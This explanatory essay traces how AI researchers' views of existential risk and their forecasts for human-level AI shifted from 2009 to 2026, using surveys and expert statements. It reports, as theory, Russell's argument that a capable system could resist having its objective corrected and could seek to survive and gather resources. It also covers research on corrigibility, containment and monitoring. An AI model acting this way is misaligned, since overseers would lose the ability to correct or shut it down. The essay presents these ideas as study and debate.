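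Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, rejected the questions themselves. He thought "human-level intelligence" was close to meaningless, wished that researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog, and saw danger only in AI so stupid that it killed people by accident. Plaisted was less dismissive. He had long wondered about these questions and was surprised that more people weren't concerned, but he wasn't worried yet because AI's problems seemed so difficult. His position seems to me close to that of the AAAI panel, in that both took comfort mainly from slow progress.

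Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Legg said the chance of human extinction within about a year of its arrival might be 5% or might be 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Legg still ranked AI as the "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Nilsson and Legg both thought that machines could quickly surpass human intelligence, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of at least 500. Legg also told Kruel that the study of these risks would remain on the fringe until people began to take seriously the idea of human-level AI within their own lifetimes.

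## Why did some AI researchers begin to worry between 2012 and 2017?

On 4 January 2015, Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, spoke at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), he, Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Yudkowsky, Vinge and Legg were on the discussion panel. Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, who had served on the 2009 panel, also attended. In 2009, that panel's members had hardly met the other groups represented at the conference.

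In his slides, Selman reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers since 2009 and wrote that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He did not say how large the fraction was, and nobody had surveyed the same researchers in both years, so this is one well-connected person's impression. He was also on the conference's planning committee, and much of his audience would have welcomed the news. But he had co-written the sceptical 2009 report, so he knew what his colleagues had thought before.

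### Machines that could see and hear

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had long had methods for reasoning, searching and planning, but these methods worked only if somebody supplied a description of the world. A planning program could work out how to fetch a cup if a person typed in the positions of the cup, the table and the door, but a robot looking at the same kitchen could not produce that description. Selman said that even Stanley, Thrun's race-winning driverless car, drove "blind". Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, researchers could feed the results into many methods developed over the previous decades, which helps explain why progress seemed to speed up.

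The success of deep learning had also surprised the field. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but Selman thought they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime. People who miss a major advance in their own field are poorly placed to say whether the next one is near or far away.

Selman said companies were also investing on a scale the field had never seen. Google paid $400 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. MIT Technology Review reported that the Chinese search company Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new laboratory and development office in Silicon Valley.

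These are all reasons to expect advanced AI sooner, and none shows that it would be dangerous. But the 2009 panel had been reassured mainly by slow progress, so faster progress was enough to worry people who had never found a flaw in the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous.

Selman still saw large gaps in AI's abilities. He gave the example of a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but AI systems of the time could not reliably work this out. He also reported no consensus on what to do. Biologists in 1975 could physically contain their experiments, but AI researchers who agreed to ban lethal autonomous drones might still be unable to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred built-in safeguards, such as provable limits on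 a system's behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor it.

Later that year, Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes won a grant to study whether superintelligence was possible and, if so, when it might arrive. In *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015), Selman described job losses as a more immediate problem that people might be neglecting. He had come to think superintelligence was worth studying, which does not mean he predicted a catastrophe.

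### The Müller–Bostrom survey

The best-known survey of the period is Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They questioned four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, just after deep learning's first big success, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the change Selman described. When respondents chose the research approaches most likely to lead to human-level AI, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, which came fourth.

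Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is an easier standard than the one AI Impacts later used under the same name. Respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. Then, assuming HLMI would exist at some point, they estimated how soon afterward machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, and how good or bad the long-run effects on humanity would be.

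| Group | Replies | 50% date for HLMI | 90% date for HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
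| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of about 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The figures for outcomes are means, and the others are medians. Müller and Bostrom summarised the results as a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040–2050, a 90% chance by 2075, superintelligence within another 30 years, and about a one-in-three chance that this would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. "Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

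The groups' answers differed more than the summary shows. About two-thirds of the replies came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Enthusiasts for general AI supplied 42% of all replies, which is why the overall date for a 50% chance of HLMI is 2040, although the other three groups gave dates from 2048 to 2050. The two groups made up mostly of established technical researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in five, and the most-cited authors gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. These lower figures are the better guide to what leading AI researchers thought, although they come from only 29 people.

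Some sceptics are also missing from the averages. For the 90% date, Müller and Bostrom left out 28 respondents who ticked "never". Counting those answers as later than any date would have pushed the median past 2075. Other sceptics refused to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether sceptics were less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded, but only three then answered. Those three did not expect HLMI especially late, but they are too few to settle the question.

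Müller and Bostrom also cited a 1972 poll in which the British AI pioneer Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial". Some computer scientists were evidently worried forty years before deep learning, when many researchers also had high hopes for AI.

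### Bostrom's book and Russell's argument

Bostrom used the survey in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the book's argument was one that Yudkowsky and colleagues had made in 2010, that an AI pursuing its own goal could take what people need. Bostrom stressed that people could be a threat to such an AI as well as a resource, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome unless people worked out how to control the AI before building it. He made the case at book length, as an Oxford professor published by a university press, and reached far more readers than the earlier work had.

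The book became a bestseller, and reviewers often quoted its most dramatic lines. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quoted Bostrom's comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". Bostrom did not predict that superintelligence was close. He wrote that the book's argument did not depend on AI being near a breakthrough, and he thought the survey medians gave too little weight to late dates. He also thought that successfully controlling superintelligence would bring enormous benefits.

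Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, put the argument in terms his colleagues used every day. AI researchers commonly build systems that maximise an objective. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued that if a system optimises *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

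Suppose a system divides a city's road budget between shortening journeys and protecting pedestrians. If its objective includes only shorter journeys, the best plan by that objective is to spend nothing on pedestrian safety. This doesn't require any hostility toward pedestrians, because any money spent on their safety leaves less for shortening journeys. A cleverer system with the same objective would only find this plan faster. Russell made the same point on the online forum Edge, where he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions.

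Russell argued that a sufficiently capable system might resist an engineer who noticed the problem and tried to correct its objective. By his reasoning, set out in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, the system would try to keep existing and to acquire resources because both would help it complete its task. This step in the argument was still theoretical at the time.

*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, quotes Russell as wanting only a convincing argument that disaster was a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", not proof that it would happen. Meeting that low standard justifies some research but not much alarm.

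He also suggested a change of method in his slides for a January 2017 conference (Future of Life Institute, 2017). A robot should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain about what those values are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. A robot unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn from it. In an earlier set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, Russell acknowledged that people are irrational and inconsistent and that their values differ. But he was encouraged by the vast amount of evidence about human behaviour, and by the fact that even unintelligent household robots would need to get human values roughly right.

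### Warnings and calls for research

Most of the public heard about the subject from people outside AI research. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history but "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". These warnings were about what could happen, and none gave a date or a probability.

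The open letter that followed the San Juan conference in January 2015 was much milder. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) contains the full text of the letter. The signers said that AI research was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or extinction. Over 8,000 people had signed by early 2016, including Musk, Hawking, Hinton and Bengio. Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell and Boden, all from the 2009 panel, also signed.

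A signature on the 2015 letter is poor evidence that somebody feared superintelligence, because several signers thought the danger was overblown. One was Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. In the March 2015 issue of Popular Science, he said human-level AI was so hard to achieve that superintelligence was not a concern for the foreseeable future. Bengio, who also signed, complained in the same article about "fear-mongering" and worried that people who believed the extreme claims might attack researchers. His views later changed considerably, and he became a prominent campaigner on AI risk.

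The worry about superintelligence appeared only in the accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Its first half covers nearer-term issues, such as unemployment, autonomous weapons and legal liability for driverless cars. It also gives an example of a badly chosen objective. If designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, when they should have asked for a clean floor, it may repeatedly dump out its dirt and clean it up again.

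In the second half, Russell and colleagues consider systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They suggest research on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to stop people from switching them off or changing them. Other suggested topics are secure containers for AI systems that might misbehave and what an intelligence explosion would involve. They argue that a "non-negligible" chance of building systems this capable in the foreseeable future is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They also reject the label "anti-AI", which critics had attached to their concerns.

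The insurance comparison is persuasive, but only if early safety research has a reasonable chance of helping. A home insurance policy is certain to pay out if the house burns down, whereas safety research done decades in advance might be useless because nobody knows what the eventual systems will look like.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The organisers started with a long list of existing proposals, revised it after a survey of participants and small-group discussions, and then polled everyone on each version. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

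Most of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but the last five concern the long term. They advise against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, because there is no consensus on those limits, and recommend strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth. They also call for efforts to reduce catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact", which a person who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept without agreeing to do anything.

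Even so, the change from 2009 is clear. Researchers at the first Asilomar meeting had suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, whereas nearly all the participants at the second agreed that nobody should confidently assume this. They were not a random sample, since the institute had invited them to a conference about beneficial AI. Some supporters also had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle about upper limits but disliked its apparent hint that superhuman AI was coming soon. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a system that decided by itself to kill people.

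### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had served on the 2009 panel and later became chief scientist at Baidu. He said in a February 2015 interview (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*) that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars one day, and pollution there might kill many of them, he said, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He repeated the comparison at a technology conference a year later (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again in 2017.

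Ng had technical reasons for thinking the problem distant. The translation systems of the time had processed nearly all the matching English and Chinese texts in existence, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of that. He inferred that humans learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, or perhaps never. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was distracting people from a more immediate problem, which was that AI was about to displace workers.

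Ng spoke of machines becoming sentient or turning evil, which doesn't answer Bostrom and Russell's worry about machines that competently pursue a badly specified goal. Such machines need not be sentient or evil. The translation example is good evidence that machines learned inefficiently, but an inefficient learner with enough data and computing power may still become very capable. Ng's point about usefulness is harder to dismiss, because if nobody can do productive work on a problem yet, even a fairly large danger is no reason to start.

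Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite view of the same uncertainty in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted to start early because they thought the safety work would take several decades. Muehlhauser also conceded that the problem might eventually seem less daunting, as the damage to the ozone layer did once governments acted. He and Ng could agree that human-level AI was decades away and still disagree about whether there was anything useful to do. Russell and his colleagues were, in effect, trying to show with their list of projects that useful work was possible.

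### The poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, also relied on the limits of current systems. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test, and Inverse reported that no entry scored above 60%. He then set out to measure what leading researchers thought. In March 2016, the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour usually reserved for people who have contributed to the field for at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

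- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that basis, 92.5% of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. He concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was plainly worried. They argued that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still deserve attention, as with climate change. They also noted that more than half of the most-cited authors in the Müller–Bostrom survey had put the chance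 of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that his poll had added useful data.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the two sets of dates are compatible. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years. Someone with those opinions would expect superintelligence well after 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's poll, and would have ticked "more than 25years". That answer covered predictions as different as 2045 and 3000, so the poll can't show how far away the fellows thought superintelligence was.

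The poll provides good evidence that very few eminent researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was close. A quarter of them thought it would never come, a large group that the Müller–Bostrom medians don't reveal. Only Müller and Bostrom provide evidence about danger, and it is thin. Their 29 most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, and a few different replies could have changed that figure noticeably. The 15% that Dafoe and Russell cited also includes outcomes that are only "on balance bad", so it can't show that most leading researchers feared extinction. A larger survey in 2016 presented Russell's argument to machine-learning researchers, and AI Impacts reported that two-thirds thought the problem was at least moderately important.

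## How have experts' dates for human-level AI moved?

The 2016 survey was the first of the AI Impacts surveys, which are the best evidence of how AI researchers' dates have moved because the organisers asked the same kind of people almost the same questions each time. The researchers' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date barely moved in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included the release of OpenAI's GPT-3. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

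More recent dates come from different groups answering different questions. In 2026 these dates ranged from 2027 to the late 2050s, and much of that spread is due to differences in who answered and what they counted as human-level AI.

### From answers to a date

In 2016 and 2022, the organisers invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers at six venues and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them.

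The question about dates had two versions, and each respondent saw only one. Half estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions produced three points on each respondent's curve of probability over time.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This gives a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set how soon and how steeply it rises. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't match three answers exactly, so they used the closest fit. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. If five people's curves gave 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% for 2047, the pooled curve would give 50% for that year.

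This method can include people who think HLMI will never come, some of whom Müller and Bostrom had to leave out. In 2023 the organisers replaced "never" with 100 million years, which gives a probability curve that stays at about zero. If one respondent in ten says "never", the other nine must average about 56% for the pooled curve to reach 50%. If the organisers had averaged the dates themselves, that one answer would have pushed the result ten million years into the future.

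### The three surveys

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 10% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Answers (HLMI / full automation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 259 / 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 461 / 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 1,714 / 774 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, but the 50% date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later, and both 10% dates also moved later. There is therefore little evidence that timelines generally shortened before 2022. The full-automation dates for 2016 and 2022 come from only 97 and 202 answers, so some of their movement is probably noise.

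In 2023 all four dates moved earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the two 50% dates among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates, and found that both had changed by more than chance would explain. With the most extreme answers excluded, the average date for HLMI had moved about 12 years earlier, plus or minus about five years.

Forecasts of narrower abilities moved by far fewer years, but the proportional change was not so different. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and on average the dates moved only one year earlier. Researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so there was less room for movement. For example, a task expected in 2030 in the first survey and 2029 in the second would have gone from eight years away to six, a quarter less. HLMI went from about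 37 years away to 24, about a third less.

The comparison with 2016 is more mixed. Researchers in the later surveys expected machines to be able to do 15 of the original survey's 18 tasks later than their predecessors had. They also gave later dates for when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for when they could replace AI researchers.

### Why two similar questions give such different dates

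In 2023, experts' 50% date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than their 50% date for HLMI. It should have been no later, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

In an earlier version of their paper, Grace and colleagues discussed several possible reasons for the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who expected a war to interrupt research might therefore give a later date for full automation, although the chance of disruption would have to be very high to explain a gap this large. The full-automation question also came after respondents had given dates for four occupations and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" do not.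 Some respondents may also have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace people.

I find the effect of picturing particular jobs the most plausible of these, but nobody has tested them separately.

The 2023 survey contains a third, cruder estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 15 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This doesn't settle which of those two estimates is better, since reaching human level in one research area is much easier than doing every job. The projection also assumes constant speed, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster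 in the second half of their time in the area.

Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 as the opinion of AI researchers is misleading until someone explains the gap between the two. In 2023, both dates moved earlier, so the direction of the change is more certain than either date.

### How much the method matters

Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years after the 2023 survey. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years after the survey. The organisers assigned the two forms at random, so the form of the question alone made a difference of 17 years, more than the whole change since 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and weight the two equally. But even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the pooled 2022 forecast, so this framing effect can't explain why the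 date moved.

The choice of curve probably matters little for HLMI, because the pooled 50% date was 24 years away, within the range of years the questions covered. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 date only from 2059 to 2060.

For full automation, however, the pooled 50% date was 93 years away, while people who started from fixed years gave its chance only within 10, 20 and 50 years. For many of them, the fitted curve therefore extends decades beyond their last answer. Suppose someone answers 5%, 10% and 25%. These answers give no reason to prefer a gamma curve over a lognormal curve, another common shape. The best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after about 115 years, but a lognormal curve that also passes within one percentage point of all three answers doesn't reach 50% until about 150 years.

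A more familiar objection is that only 17% of the invited researchers replied in 2022 and 15% in 2023. At the 2023 rate, if respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and everyone else would have said 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%, because nonrespondents outnumber respondents by almost six to one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods calls 15% reasonable for a survey of this size. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. The comparison is fair, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

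The better defence is that the organisers took precautions against bias and looked for it. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong opinions about risk had little reason to reply more often than others. They also paid each respondent $50, after payment substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. Of the people who opened the survey, 85% answered at least one question.

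Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but citation counts had no significant effect on the dates respondents predicted for HLMI. People in Asia also responded somewhat less often. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a more representative sample might give a slightly earlier date.

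These checks would not show whether people who enjoy speculating about the future were more likely to reply than others of the same region and seniority. But a bias of that kind would probably have affected both surveys, which makes the 13-year change more reliable than the 2047 date itself, unless ChatGPT changed who replied. The new venues don't explain the change either, since researchers who published there gave dates for HLMI that differed by only about three months from those given by researchers at the original two conferences.

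### Why the 2016 dates were later than earlier ones

Three or four years before the first AI Impacts survey, Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, and even the most-cited authors had said 2050. The 2016 survey's date was 2061, probably because the surveys differed in at least three ways that would make it later, and not because researchers had become more pessimistic during a period of rapid progress in deep learning.

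AI Impacts set a much higher standard for HLMI than Müller and Bostrom did. It also wrote to authors at the two conferences regardless of their interest in the subject, whereas many of Müller and Bostrom's replies came from enthusiasts for general AI. Müller and Bostrom also asked only for the years that matched fixed probabilities, and this way of asking produces earlier dates. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed, so the shift from 2040 to 2061 can't be read as a change of opinion.

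### After human-level AI

AI Impacts also asked survey respondents how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years, which is close to asking about superintelligence. The median answers were 10% and 50% in 2016, and 10% and 60% in 2023.

Respondents also judged the argument that technological progress would become much faster once AI systems did nearly all research. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. So in 2023 researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than before, but had hardly changed their minds about what would happen next. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI imply at least a 30% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077. This figure is rough because it combines answers from different people.

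### The missing 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote in a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon, and AI Impacts was still promising them in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, lists the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys but no later one, and the 2024 results do not seem to have appeared since. The latest available date for human-level AI from this series is therefore three years old, and that date has previously moved by 13 years in fourteen months.

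### LEAP's dates

LEAP provides more recent forecasts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes it as a three-year project, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that its panel receives a new survey every month. Many of the panel's experts are not AI researchers, so its dates should not be read as a continuation of the AI Impacts series.

In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would meet its threshold for AGI, which is to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work. (A footnote to the results words this differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance.)

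The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Asked when this would happen if it happened at all, the experts gave a median year of 2050. To get the overall chance of it happening by a given year, the conditional chance must be multiplied by 80%.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
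| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation between those two rows gives about 2057. The exact date is uncertain because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Anyone who gave both median answers must still put the 50% date after 2050, though readers can easily mistake 2050 for that date.

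LEAP's date for AGI is ten years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though LEAP's AGI does not have to do any physical work. We can't conclude from the difference that experts became more cautious after 2023, since different people answered different questions.

Panelists may also expect AGI to exist before most of their colleagues agree that it does. A panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2045, but that the panel will take five years to agree, should answer LEAP's question with 2050. The opposite error is possible if the panel declares AGI too early. The project is planned to last three years, so panelists must also assume that someone will still be surveying the panel in 2050.

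The institute words questions this way so that it can eventually score them. Anyone can count a panel's votes, even if people still disagree about whether AGI exists in 2050.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed the answers to a similar question. Its LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks and outcompete any human software engineer. The institute originally announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

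A blogger who writes as titotal explained why these are different. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, the expert expects the panel to recognise it with a 90% chance. If it is not, the expert sees a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

This expert would give a 36% chance of a "rapid" verdict while believing that rapid progress itself has only a 23% chance.

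The actual question instead asked what share of the panel would call progress rapid. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway, should answer 23%. That answer matches the published figure, even though the expert sees no chance of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspected that many others had too, because the question was three and a half pages long.

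The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, defended asking experts to predict the panel's answers, arguing that this can still produce useful information when a stubborn panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens. He also said the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. That seems right for the report as a whole, but the question was one of the few about AI progress in general. Asking panelists directly what they believe and then asking a second question that can be scored, as titotal proposed, would have avoided the problem.

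The AGI question from 2026 has only part of this problem. Its answer is a probability, but it is the probability that most of the panel will agree.

### Superforecasters, safety leaders and company heads

Superforecasters in LEAP gave almost the same answers as the experts. They put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then, which works out to about a 40% chance by 2047. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given roughly a 20% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Their estimate for mid-century therefore about doubled, while their estimate for the end of the century hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the two groups of superforecasters were not identical, and the tournament asked whether one philosopher, Nick Bostrom, would affirm that AGI existed, instead of relying on a panel's judgement.

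People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, at the median. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. That includes a lot of physical work, and several respondents said their dates would be earlier for computer jobs alone. Even so, the latest 50% date any of them gave was 2045, five years before the conditional median of LEAP's experts. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap.

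Heads of AI companies give even earlier dates. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested a hard test of whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

In November 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, a much lower standard than Hassabis's. His estimate is close to the forecast he gave Kruel in 2011, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

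Some forecasters outside the companies agree that a major change is very close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Such a system might still be unable to run a court case or a hospital ward, so the forecast is about AI research and only indirectly about AGI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year". This is an early possibility, so it can't be compared with a date that carries a 50% chance.

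| Who gave the date | When | What AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, with most of the panel agreeing | 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 |
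| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 40% by 2047 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 50% by 2033 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Match the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029, with no stated probability |
| Legg | November 2026 | Do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |

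The people who gave dates in autumn 2026 also had several more months of evidence than LEAP's panelists had in the spring. The panelists might well have given earlier dates in November, so some of the gap between them and Legg may come from timing. The safety leaders can't have had later evidence than the panelists, because they answered two months before them.

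## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is, and has that changed?

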